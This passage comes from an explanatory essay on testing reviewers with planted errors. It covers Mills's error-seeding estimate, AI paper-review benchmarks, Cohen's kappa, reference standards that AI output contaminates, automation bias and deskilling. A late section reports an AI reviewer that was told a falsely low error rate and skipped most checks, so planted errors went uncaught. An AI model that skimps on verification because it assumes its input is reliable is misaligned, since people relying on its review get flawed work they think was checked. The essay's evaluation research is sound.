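The method also needs many projections. In the earlier half-years of the data, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, which took 159 to 324 projections, depending on the half-year. Screeners averaged 345 in six months. A code reviewer who handles 20 changes a week, with bugs planted in 3% of them, would need more than three years to see 100. So in most kinds of expert review, a live test can probably measure a team's performance but not each member's.

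Catch rates at the airport rose over the four years, but the data can't show whether screeners improved or came to recognise the pictures, which came from two libraries of about 1,000 images each. The data also gave no usable false-alarm rate, because the system recorded only total rejections, and screeners reject many bags for liquids or electronics packed in the wrong place. Showing screeners stored pictures of entire bags, some without a threat, would allow a proper count of false alarms, but this works only where the screener can't see the actual bag on the belt.

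### Estimating the errors that remain

Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors, those that arose in ordinary work, are still in the material. Harlan Mills suggested this for computer programs. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, compares the method to a wildlife census. A biologist who releases marked fish into a lake and later nets a sample can estimate the population from the share of the sample that is marked.

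Suppose a tester plants S errors in a program. A reviewer finds s of them and also finds n natural errors. If planted and natural errors are equally easy to find, the reviewer has found the same share of both. Writing N for the total number of natural errors, n/N = s/S, and therefore

N = n · S / s

If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors and 30 natural errors, N is 30 × 20 / 12, or 50. The reviewer finds 60% of the planted errors, so the 30 natural errors should be 60% of all the natural errors, which leaves 20 unfound.

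If natural errors are only half as easy to find, the reviewer who catches 60% of planted errors catches 30% of natural ones, so the 30 already found are 30% of 100. That leaves 70 errors in the program instead of 20, though the test results are the same. In general, if natural errors are r times as easy to find as planted ones, the true total is Mills's estimate divided by r, and the test can't measure r. Cameron (2013) states the condition in the lecture notes *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* that the planted faults have to be representative of actual ones.

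The Pascal experiment, which produced 408 programs with one planted error each, gives this condition some support. Both the planted and the natural errors ranged from easy to very hard to find. However, the researchers measured difficulty by how long a running program took to fail. A bug that takes weeks to crash a program might be obvious to someone reading the code, so the result is only weak evidence about r for human reviewers.

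Chance adds more uncertainty. In an example from the Air Force report, a reviewer finds 25 errors, including 6 of the 20 planted, which gives an estimate of 63 natural errors. If 5 of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would have been 80, and if 4 had been, it would have been 105. For the reviewer who found 12 out of 20, a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%. Even if natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, that range puts the total anywhere between 38 and 78.

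Some errors are also hard for everyone to find. As the Air Force report points out, a reviewer who can realistically find only the easier bugs will produce an estimate of only those bugs. One remedy is to sort errors by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each group. Suppose the reviewer found 9 of 10 easy planted errors and 3 of 10 hard ones, along with 30 natural errors, 18 easy and 12 hard. The estimates are then 20 easy natural errors and 40 hard ones, or 60 in all, compared with 50 from the pooled figures. This requires someone to judge how hard each natural error was to find after it has been found, which is not easy to do fairly.

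### AI reviewers and 100 planted errors

Researchers now use planted errors to test AI reviewers as well. An early large benchmark, FLAWS (2025), contained 713 papers, each with one error. Litvak's benchmark has 100 errors in 10 open-access psychology papers and covers problems with statistics, measurement, causal claims and generalisation. The best single system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of them, while Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Together, the systems tested found 93.

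Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but different models often found different ones. Refine.ink, a commercial tool that costs about $50 a paper, found only 57 errors, but more of them were ones the best model had missed than with any other system. Litvak tested all of these systems between March and June 2026, and newer models have since come out, so the exact ranking matters less than the fact that different systems often catch different errors. The best result doesn't seem limited to psychology, since Litvak cites a University of Chicago group that planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and found 71.6% of them with its best configuration.

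GPT-5.5's 71% isn't directly comparable with the 30% or so that journal reviewers found, because the errors and papers were different and the reviewers, unlike GPT-5.5, had reason to stop after a few fatal flaws. The gap is still large enough that the AI may well be better at this task. But GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, of which about seven could be planted errors, and Litvak didn't check how many of the others were correct. Counting false positives can change scores substantially. In *SciReview*, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the planted errors on average, but its score fell to 10% under a rule that disqualified any run with a false positive, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45%.

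None of these tests included a human reviewer. They measure a in the earlier equation for the assisted catch rate, the share of flaws the AI flags, but not k or h, which depend on the reviewer. With a at 71%, a reviewer who keeps 95% of the correct flags (k) and finds 20% of the flaws the AI missed (h) would catch 73% of all flaws. If the reviewer tires of reading 51 comments, keeps only 60% of the correct ones and finds 10% of what the AI missed, the catch rate drops to 46%. The reviewer rates in both examples are hypothetical, and Litvak's results can't rule out either set.

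The results help show where a person is most needed. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, in which Litvak had deleted something from the paper. In one case, the deleted text covered the study's preregistration (a public record of the plan made before the study began) and a statement that the paper reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would ask about this. That sounds right, but nobody tested it by giving the altered papers to human reviewers.

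Omissions aren't always hard for AI to catch. Tu and colleagues found that models noticed missing disclosures more readily than exaggerated claims. This may depend on whether the remaining text hints at the omission. A reviewer who reads about interviews with patients would expect the paper to mention ethics approval, but nothing in the text shows that a statement about unreported measures is missing.

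Omissions are awkward to plant. Many real papers also lack the statement that the tester removes, so the tester needs an agreed rule, such as a reporting checklist, before treating its absence as an error. The reviewer also has no wrong sentence to point to, so it may be unclear whether a vague remark that the methods section "lacks detail" deserves credit. Planting only false statements would be easier, but the test would then leave out the flaws that AI systems seem most likely to miss.

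### When planted errors mislead

The catch rate for planted errors depends partly on their source. Tu and colleagues had eight models write errors and tested how well various models found them. On average, the detectors found 62% of the errors written by GPT-5 but only 43% of those written by Grok-4. Models were also often more precise on errors they wrote themselves. If a tester uses the same model to plant errors and assist reviewers, the assisted group may get more help than it would with natural errors.

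The mix of errors matters too. Litvak spread the 100 errors evenly over the categories, but nobody knows how common each category is in real papers. Litvak suggests estimating this from the errors AI reviewers find in unaltered papers. If they usually catch 10% of some type, the true number would be ten times what they report. This applies Mills's estimate to one category at a time. It fails for the flaws that matter most here, because the formula divides by zero when the systems catch none of the planted errors in a category.

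Tests usually contain far more flaws than ordinary work does. The airport projected threats onto 2.9% of bags, whereas a quarter of the images in the laboratory study by Riz à Porta and colleagues contained one. A reviewer who keeps finding errors has reason to stay alert, so a test with many flaws may hide the loss of vigilance that assisted review could cause. But realistic rates require many items. Planting 50 errors at a prevalence of 1% takes 5,000 items, which favours spreading the test over months of live work, as airports do, rather than running it in one afternoon.

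Reviewers may also behave differently if they know about the test. Godlee and colleagues left one group of reviewers unaware that they were in a study. Across that group and an otherwise identical group who knew, reviewers found an average of 1.9 of the eight weaknesses, and none of the trial's groups differed significantly. The trial *Effect of blinding and unmasking on the quality of a peer review* also kept some reviewers uninformed and found no apparent effect on the quality of their reports. These results are reassuring about reviewers who know in general terms that they are taking part in research, but less so about reviewers who work out which items are fake. In the BMJ trial, some reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the test papers came from published articles. Some of them assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with them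 and looked harder.

An AI assistant could make this worse if it has web access or saw the original paper in training, because it might notice the alteration without understanding why it is wrong. Using unpublished material avoids that problem. Screeners at the airport knew that the system was monitoring them but not when a projection would appear, and a similar general notice seems a fair compromise for other workplaces. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe once the system confirms that it added nothing.

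The choice of which errors to plant can also determine the result. Suppose unassisted reviewers catch 60% of planted errors and 45% of natural ones. The AI flags 90% of the planted errors, because they resemble examples it has seen, but only 25% of the natural ones. If reviewers keep 95% of correct flags and find 20% of what the AI misses, the assisted catch rate is 87.5% on planted errors and about 39% on natural ones. The test would show a gain of 27.5 points, even though the AI lowers the catch rate on natural errors by about six points. Comparing assisted and unassisted reviewers on the same planted errors doesn't remove this bias, because the difference in difficulty between planted and natural errors isn't the same for the AI as for people.

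A set of planted errors can also be biased against the AI. *SciReview* tested candidate errors on several leading models and used the results to sort the errors into difficulty levels. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to challenge models, but in a test of assisted people, a set made up mostly of errors the AI misses would make the tool look useless.

A tester can still choose errors this way if they report results separately for errors the AI flagged and errors it missed. Suppose the AI has flagged 20 of the planted errors and missed another 20, and assisted reviewers catch 19 of the first group and 4 of the second. The raw catch rate is 57.5%, but it depends on the tester's choice to use equal groups. If the AI flags 70% of natural errors, meaning those nobody planted, weighting the two catch rates accordingly gives 72.5%. To estimate that 70%, experts have to find natural errors and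 agree on them. The tester can report the catch rate for errors the AI missed, 4 out of 20, without weighting.

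## Deciding what counts as an error when experts disagree

Testers know where they planted errors, but nobody has a list of the natural ones, so experts have to decide which items are flawed before anyone can score a reviewer. Their answers make up the reference standard. The court-file experiment mentioned earlier needed labels to establish that its reviewers were accurate. If the reference standard is wrong, a reviewer may lose marks for reporting a real flaw or lose none for missing one.

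### Building a reference standard

Most reference standards start with two or more experts who label every item independently. The simplest way to settle disagreements is a majority vote. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 97% of the time. But people often make the same mistakes. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority voting would have raised this to 75.6% if their mistakes had been unrelated, but it raised accuracy to only 70.5%.

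Voting can also produce the wrong answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports a study that asked 80 people 50 questions about the process behind an AI model's written reasoning. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the people chose the same answer, but that answer was right on only 40% of those questions. Experts judging familiar material should do better, but a large majority still doesn't prove that an answer is right.

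Adjudication replaces the vote with a discussion or a senior expert's decision. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), two pathologists graded 115 throat biopsies separately and then met to discuss the slides they disagreed on. A meeting can bring out evidence that one of them overlooked. But they don't discuss slides that both got wrong in the same way, so the meeting can't correct those errors.

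It helps if the experts who set the reference have more information than the reviewers being tested. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025), two consultants located the fractures with access to the patients' earlier X-rays, which the seven radiologists being tested did not have. The reference can also come from a different kind of evidence. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), clinicians guessed the cause of a hoarse voice from recordings, and the reference came from looking at the larynx, with tissue samples to confirm any cancer.

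Without such extra evidence, the reference can't include flaws that don't show in the material. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* covers 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation at the root of a tooth. In 33 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image the AI read. The review also cites an experiment on human jaws in which a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the disease that microscopy confirmed, although in dogs the figure for X-rays was 77%. If the true figure is close to 27%, a reviewer could score 100% against readings of those X-rays and still miss most of the disease.

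Later outcomes can provide evidence that the original material lacks. *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Ponsiglione, Di Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) used biopsies, and two years of follow-up for men whose scans had looked clear. It had to exclude ten men who had neither a tissue result nor conclusive follow-up. Breast-screening studies can also count cancers that appear between screenings, though only seven of the 13 studies in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* linked clear mammograms to a cancer registry.

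The best evidence of an error in code is often a test that fails. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that criticized a chemistry paper's software for having no protection against a certain kind of matrix. The reviewer ran the same calculation on such a matrix and got an error. This shows that the code can fail, but an expert still has to judge whether it failed in the paper's own calculations and whether this matters for the conclusions.

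### Cohen's kappa

Testers usually report how often the experts agreed before relying on their labels. Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 files.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 2 | 3 |
| First reviewer passes | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94 files. But each flags only 5% of files, so they would agree on most of them even if they flagged at random. Both would flag a file 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both would pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), for a total of 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they used:

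κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Raw agreement is misleading here because most of it comes from the 92 files that nobody flagged. Two reviewers who each flagged five files, with none in common, would still agree on 90% of the files, but their kappa would be −0.05.

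Kappa is also very imprecise when flaws are rare and the sample is small, because it then depends on very few files. If one reviewer withdraws their flag from one of the two files that both reviewers flagged, kappa falls from 0.37 to 0.19. If that reviewer instead flags one more file, which the other had already flagged, kappa rises to 0.52.

It also changes with how common errors are, even when the reviewers stay the same. For example, two invoice clerks might each catch 70% of wrong invoices and query 5% of correct ones, and their mistakes might be unrelated.

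| Share of invoices that are wrong | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 0.45 |
| 10% | 87% | 0.37 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.08 |

The clerks are equally good in every row, yet raw agreement goes up as kappa goes down. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* advises caution with kappa when one of the two verdicts applies to more than about 60% of cases, as it does in nearly all expert review. A reader who compares kappas from a screening programme and a specialist clinic therefore learns little about which has the more consistent reviewers.

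One alternative is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the 100 files, it estimates chance agreement at 9.5% and gives a score of 0.93. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes AC1 as less affected by rare conditions, but says the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "substantial" or "almost perfect", don't suit it. AC1 can also be misleadingly high, since the reviewers who never flagged the same file would score 0.89. When flaws are rare, publishing the four counts is probably more useful, because readers can then see that only two of the eight flagged files were flagged by both reviewers.

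### Agreement that comes from the AI

Suppose an AI flags five of the 100 files and both reviewers adopt its list. They now agree on every file, so kappa is 1 even if all five flags are wrong.

The table shows three of several recent experiments that report both agreement and accuracy, with and without AI. They use different types of kappa and different tasks, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

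| Study | Readers | Kappa, without and with AI | Catch rate, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues | 8 pathologists | 0.62 to 0.74 | 82.7% to 88.8% of invasive cancers |
| Pauling and colleagues | 7 radiologists | 0.53 to 0.66 | 79.9% to 77.1% of fractures |
| Ponsiglione and colleagues | 6 readers of prostate scans | 0.58 to 0.57 | 89% to 87% of significant cancers |

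Agreement and accuracy often rise together. Both rose in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where kappa went from 0.55 to 0.76. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, kappa went from 0.49 to 0.61 while the less experienced readers became more accurate. An AI that is usually right will pull people towards the right answer, which also makes them agree more often.

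The fracture study shows that agreement can rise even when radiologists miss more fractures. The AI alone found only 61% of the 206 fractures, fewer than the radiologists did. With its help, the average radiologist marked 22 fewer false fractures but also about six fewer real ones, and overall accuracy rose from 76.3% to 80.0%. On a looser count, which credits a radiologist for marking anything in an examination that contains a fracture, the catch rate rose from 87.9% to 91.9%. All seven radiologists read the examinations without AI first, so practice may explain some of these changes.

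In the prostate study, the readers looked at the AI's output straight after their own reading and changed only 35 of 600 scores, so kappa hardly moved.

Even where accuracy improves, the remaining mistakes may be ones the AI also makes. In Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues' study, pathologists made 312 readings of cancer slides with AI help and missed the cancer in 35. The AI had also missed it in 19 of those, all from the same six slides. In five cases, the same pathologist had recognised the cancer when working alone. The pathologists still caught the cancer in 29 of the 48 readings of those six slides (60%), so they were not simply copying the AI.

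In a study of 32 clinicians by Hou and colleagues, agreement with the AI's suggested diagnosis rose from 46.4% to 63.0% after the clinicians saw it. Their accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points on cases where the AI was right and fell by 8.7 points where it was wrong. Because the AI was right about 72% of the time, overall accuracy still rose from 49.8% to 56.8%.

Reviewers can also misread agreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people saw separate AI outputs based on different kinds of data. The researchers kept the AI's overall advice 75% accurate whether or not these outputs agreed, but people followed the advice more often, and caught fewer of its errors, when the outputs agreed.

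AI help doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, people who had AI during the task were right 75.5% of the time. Majority voting raised their accuracy by seven percentage points, compared with under three for people without AI. The AI-assisted group's remaining mistakes were more varied, perhaps because different people rejected different pieces of bad advice.

### A reference that the AI helped to make

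The problem becomes harder to detect when the experts who set the reference have seen the AI's output. Suppose some material contains 100 real flaws and the AI flags 70. A panel that sees the AI's output records those 70 and finds 10 more, so the reference lists 80 flaws and the remaining 20 count as sound.

An assisted reviewer then finds 67 of the AI's 70 flaws and 5 of the panel's 10. That is 72 of the 80 flaws on the list, a score of 90%, though the true catch rate is 72%. An unassisted reviewer also finds 72 of the 100 real flaws, but these are spread evenly across the 100. About 58 of them are on the list, for a score of 72%, and the other 14 count as false alarms. The test shows an 18-point gain from AI even though both reviewers caught the same number of flaws.

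The effect is worse for flaws that the AI missed. The assisted reviewer found 5 of these 30 flaws, or 17%. Measured against the panel's list, the rate appears to be 5 of 10, or 50%, because the panel overlooked the other 20.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) measured this kind of bias. People labelled quotations by topic, some after seeing an AI's suggestions, and the researchers used the majority answer from five people as the reference. They scored the AI by F1, which combines precision and catch rate on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama, another model, the scores were 0.44 and 0.79. The labels were matters of judgement, so some suggestions may have improved them. But majority voting doesn't protect a reference from this bias when all the voters have seen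 the same suggestions.

Sometimes the AI's own output helps determine the reference answer it is tested against. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in a commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticise a test of commercial software that reads X-rays of cats and dogs. The test used as its reference the majority opinion of the radiologists, fewer than six per case on average, and the software itself. Joslyn and colleagues call this circular because the software helped decide whether its own answer was right.

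One precaution is to hide the AI's output from the panel, as Hou and colleagues did with the three senior doctors who settled inconsistent cases. But a panel working alone may overlook real flaws that the AI found, and an assisted reviewer who correctly confirms one is then scored as raising a false alarm. A fairer method is to collect every flaw reported by the panel, the reviewers or the AI, and have experts judge each one on its evidence without knowing who reported it, though this still misses flaws that nobody reported.

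Some disputes will remain after that. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, recommends documenting how the labels were produced and repeating the analysis under other labelling assumptions. A tester could score reviewers once on flaws that every expert accepts and again on flaws that at least one accepts. If assisted reviewers do better on only one of the two scores, the result depends on what counts as an error.

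### Forty-five scientists judge human and AI reviews

Kim and colleagues had experts judge human and AI criticisms by the same rules, using 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Many earlier studies checked whether an AI's verdict on a paper matched the human one, but human verdicts are an unreliable standard. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference sent some submissions to two committees, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

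The researchers therefore split the reviews into 2,960 single criticisms. Some came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI agents, which could read the paper's files, run its code and search the web. Forty-five scientists in matching fields spent 469 hours judging the criticisms. They first decided whether each one was correct, then how significant it was, and then whether it had enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

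| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer, but a larger share of their correct points were important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 did significantly better than that reviewer, and the other two AI reviewers did about as well. Newer models have since replaced all three.

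The comparison may favour the AI somewhat. Each AI could make at most five criticisms per paper and was told to raise only significant ones, while human reviews averaged nearly nine and could point out typos. Anyone who lists only their five best points will tend to get a higher average rating, although Kim and colleagues consider the cap a stricter test for the AI. The rating form also showed the scientists which reviews came from an AI, which could have biased them in either direction.

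A second scientist independently judged 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 and call 0.82 "almost perfect", but that label comes from a scale for kappa and doesn't suit AC1. The published figures imply that both scientists rejected only about 35 criticisms and disagreed on about 130. Across the study, the scientists marked roughly 88% of criticisms as correct, so a person who marked every criticism correct would have matched them about as often as they matched each other. Kim and colleagues also tested an AI judge as a cheaper substitute for the scientists. It agreed with them on correctness 87.9% of the time, which is also about what marking every criticism correct would achieve.

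The scientists agreed 59.9% of the time when they rated significance on three levels. They had no training or calibration session, and discussing a few examples beforehand might have improved agreement. Such disagreements partly cancel out in an average over 82 papers, but they matter more to anyone using the individual judgements as a list of real flaws.

The study can't give a catch rate, because nobody knows which flaws all the reviewers missed. It does show that one person's list would be an incomplete reference. Only about 26% of a human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another human's review of the same paper. About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing any human had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. A test that used the human reviews as its answer key would have counted all of these unmatched criticisms as false alarms.

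Adding AI reviewers would fill the gaps more slowly than adding people. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two humans. Agreement among three AI reviewers about a flaw is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people working independently.

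## How AI help changes the way reviewers search

Once testers have a reliable list of flaws, they can find out why assisted reviewers miss some of them. A reviewer who finds only 20% of the flaws the AI missed may have assumed that anything unflagged was fine, spent most of the time near the flags, stopped early, or seen the flaws and decided they weren't worth reporting. The right fix depends on the cause, and testers need a separate comparison to check for each one.

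| Change in the reviewer | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Follows wrong flags | The same sound items, with a false flag and without any AI |
| Overlooks what the AI did not flag | The same AI-missed flaws, with and without the AI |
| Looks mainly where the AI pointed | The same unflagged flaw, with and without a flag elsewhere in the item |
| Searches for less time | Assisted and unassisted reviewers who both get a fixed amount of time |
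| Shifts the threshold for reporting | Catch rate and false-alarm rate together, on unflagged items |
| Loses skill through disuse | The same reviewers working without AI before and after a period of using it, alongside others who never had it |

### Wrong flags and missing flags

Experiments with mammogram readers have found both forms of automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. The problem may not be specific to machines, because in another experiment cited in the review, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when it seemed to come from a human expert.

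The best evidence on what happens when AI fails to flag a case comes from an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026). Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Because the readers saw the same cases both ways, differences in case difficulty can't explain the gap. But the study had only ten readers, and its test set contained unusually many AI errors, so the drop in ordinary screening could be quite different.

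A reader can also miss a cancer that the AI flagged. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acted as second readers after an AI and missed the cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. The AI had also missed it in 32 of those. In the other 13, the AI had marked the cancer and the radiologist dismissed the mark. Searching unflagged areas more carefully would not have prevented those 13 misses.

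Eye tracking can also show whether people look mainly where the AI points. Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel lining when software marked possible polyps. In a 2025 letter, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov say they think this means that endoscopists wait for the marks instead of searching systematically. That is plausible, but a more efficient search could also shorten the path, so studies should also measure how many unflagged flaws reviewers catch. In the study by Taib and colleagues, gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong, which suggests that readers weren't simply looking less at everything. For documents and code, a log of which pages or files a reviewer opened is an easy substitute for eye tracking, though it can't show whether someone read only the flagged lines.

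A change in how much evidence reviewers require before reporting an error is easy to confuse with careless searching. Suppose that on unflagged items, reviewers' catch rate falls from 60% to 40% when they get an AI, and that their false-alarm rate used to be 5%. If they now require stronger evidence but can still tell flawed items from sound ones as well as before, false alarms should drop to about 1.6%. If they skip a third of the unflagged items, both rates fall by a third, and false alarms drop to 3.3%. If false alarms stay at 5%, reviewers have become worse at telling flawed items from sound ones. Distinguishing these three cases takes many sound items, but it matters because an instruction to report anything doubtful might help reviewers who require too much evidence and would do nothing about skipped items.

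### When flaws are rare

Even without an AI, people searching for targets, such as airport screeners, miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported this low-prevalence effect in *Nature* in 2005, based on experiments in which people searched images for a target.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary screening than in the session. But no patient's care depended on the session, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

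When an AI sorts cases by risk, it makes flaws more common in one pile and rarer in the other. For example, 10,000 mammograms might include 60 cancers, a rate of 0.6%. The AI puts 2,000 mammograms in a high-risk pile that contains 54 of the cancers, and the other 8,000 in a low-risk pile that contains six. The rate in the high-risk pile is 2.7%, which should make a radiologist less likely to miss a cancer there. The rate in the low-risk pile is 0.075%, or one in about 1,300, so radiologists are likely to do worst on the six cancers that the AI ranked wrongly and only a person can catch. Shuffling the piles together and hiding the AI's ranking would restore the original 0.6% rate but would lose most of the benefit of sorting. A tester can measure the effect by placing the same AI-missed flaws in a batch with many other flaws and in a batch with few, then comparing how often reviewers catch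 them.

Correct flags can be rare too. Sánchez reports that only 12% of the alerts from a sepsis-warning system used in hundreds of US hospitals were correct. If the low-prevalence effect applies here, clinicians would wrongly dismiss a larger share of the correct alerts than if most alerts were correct, but the study of that system did not measure how clinicians responded.

### How long a reviewer should check

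Spending less time on material that seldom contains a flaw can be sensible. Lijo works out how much less with a model from search theory, which the US Navy developed in the 1940s. If a draft contains a flaw, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa, unrelated to Cohen's) is the average time it takes to find a flaw that is there. With κ at five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of flaws in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Each extra minute finds less than the one before.

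Suppose a share q of drafts are flawed, a flaw takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and it costs somebody c minutes if it escapes. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. That gives a best checking time of

V* = κ · ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If the AI's error rate q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so q† is about 0.85%. If 30% of drafts are flawed, the reviewer should check each for 17.8 minutes, and 0.85% of drafts will go out with a flaw.

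If the reviewer instead believes that only 3% are flawed, the same formula gives 6.3 minutes of checking, and 8.5% of drafts go out with a flaw, ten times as many. The reviewer looks more productive, finishing each draft about 12 minutes sooner, including repairs. But the extra escaped flaws add about 46 minutes per draft later, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would lose only seven minutes per draft, so it is better to trust the AI too little than too much.

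The model also predicts that a better AI won't reduce escaped flaws until its error rate drops below 0.85%, when checking stops being worthwhile. Until then, a reviewer who knows the true error rate checks less as the AI improves, so 0.85% of all drafts get through with a flaw whether the AI gets 30% of drafts wrong or 3%. To be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no flaw in any of them.

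These exact figures depend on the strong assumptions that each draft has at most one flaw that matters, there are no false alarms, and the reviewer decides in advance how long to check. The direction of the over-trust result holds more generally. Lijo proves that a reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks longer, and never lets fewer flaws through, than one who knows it, however the chance of finding a flaw grows with time. The proof still assumes a reviewer who cares about the consequences of escaped flaws. A reviewer who never has to deal with them might check just as little while knowing the true error rate, and the two would look alike from the outside.

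### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested the over-trust prediction on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and set the hypotheses and analysis before the main run. Each draft was a brief with nine financial figures from three companies' filings. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. It was told to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, which made a full check worthwhile whenever more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

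In the main comparison, 12 of 40 drafts contained a planted wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer caught all 12. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per draft and looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews. A wrong figure remained in nine of the 40 briefs (22.5%). Based on the times given in the prompt, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of lost time later.

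The reviewer caught fewer errors entirely because it looked up fewer lines. It corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that showed the error. Lijo also ran a version of the fixed-time comparison that fixed the number of lookups instead of the minutes. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. With the same number of lookups, the reviewer that had the false error rate did no worse than expected from these figures.

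However, the reviewer didn't follow the formula for V*. When Lijo varied the true error rate and stated it correctly, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, although a partial check would have caught some errors. It skipped checking at a stated 3%, which is unsurprising because the prices in the prompt made a full check not worth the time at that rate. The experiment is not evidence about people, because they don't usually get set prices for their mistakes, and they get bored, which a fresh language model session presumably doesn't.

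### Colonoscopy after the AI arrives

Most of the evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that installed polyp-marking software in late 2021. Afterwards, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before installation with those done on AI-free days in the three months after it, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures with the system in place.

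Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

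On days with the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A trial run in those months would have shown a gain of about three points from the AI, even though doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had it. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance. If the fall on AI-free days is real, an unassisted baseline from people who use the AI the rest of the week may be too low and make the tool look better than it is.

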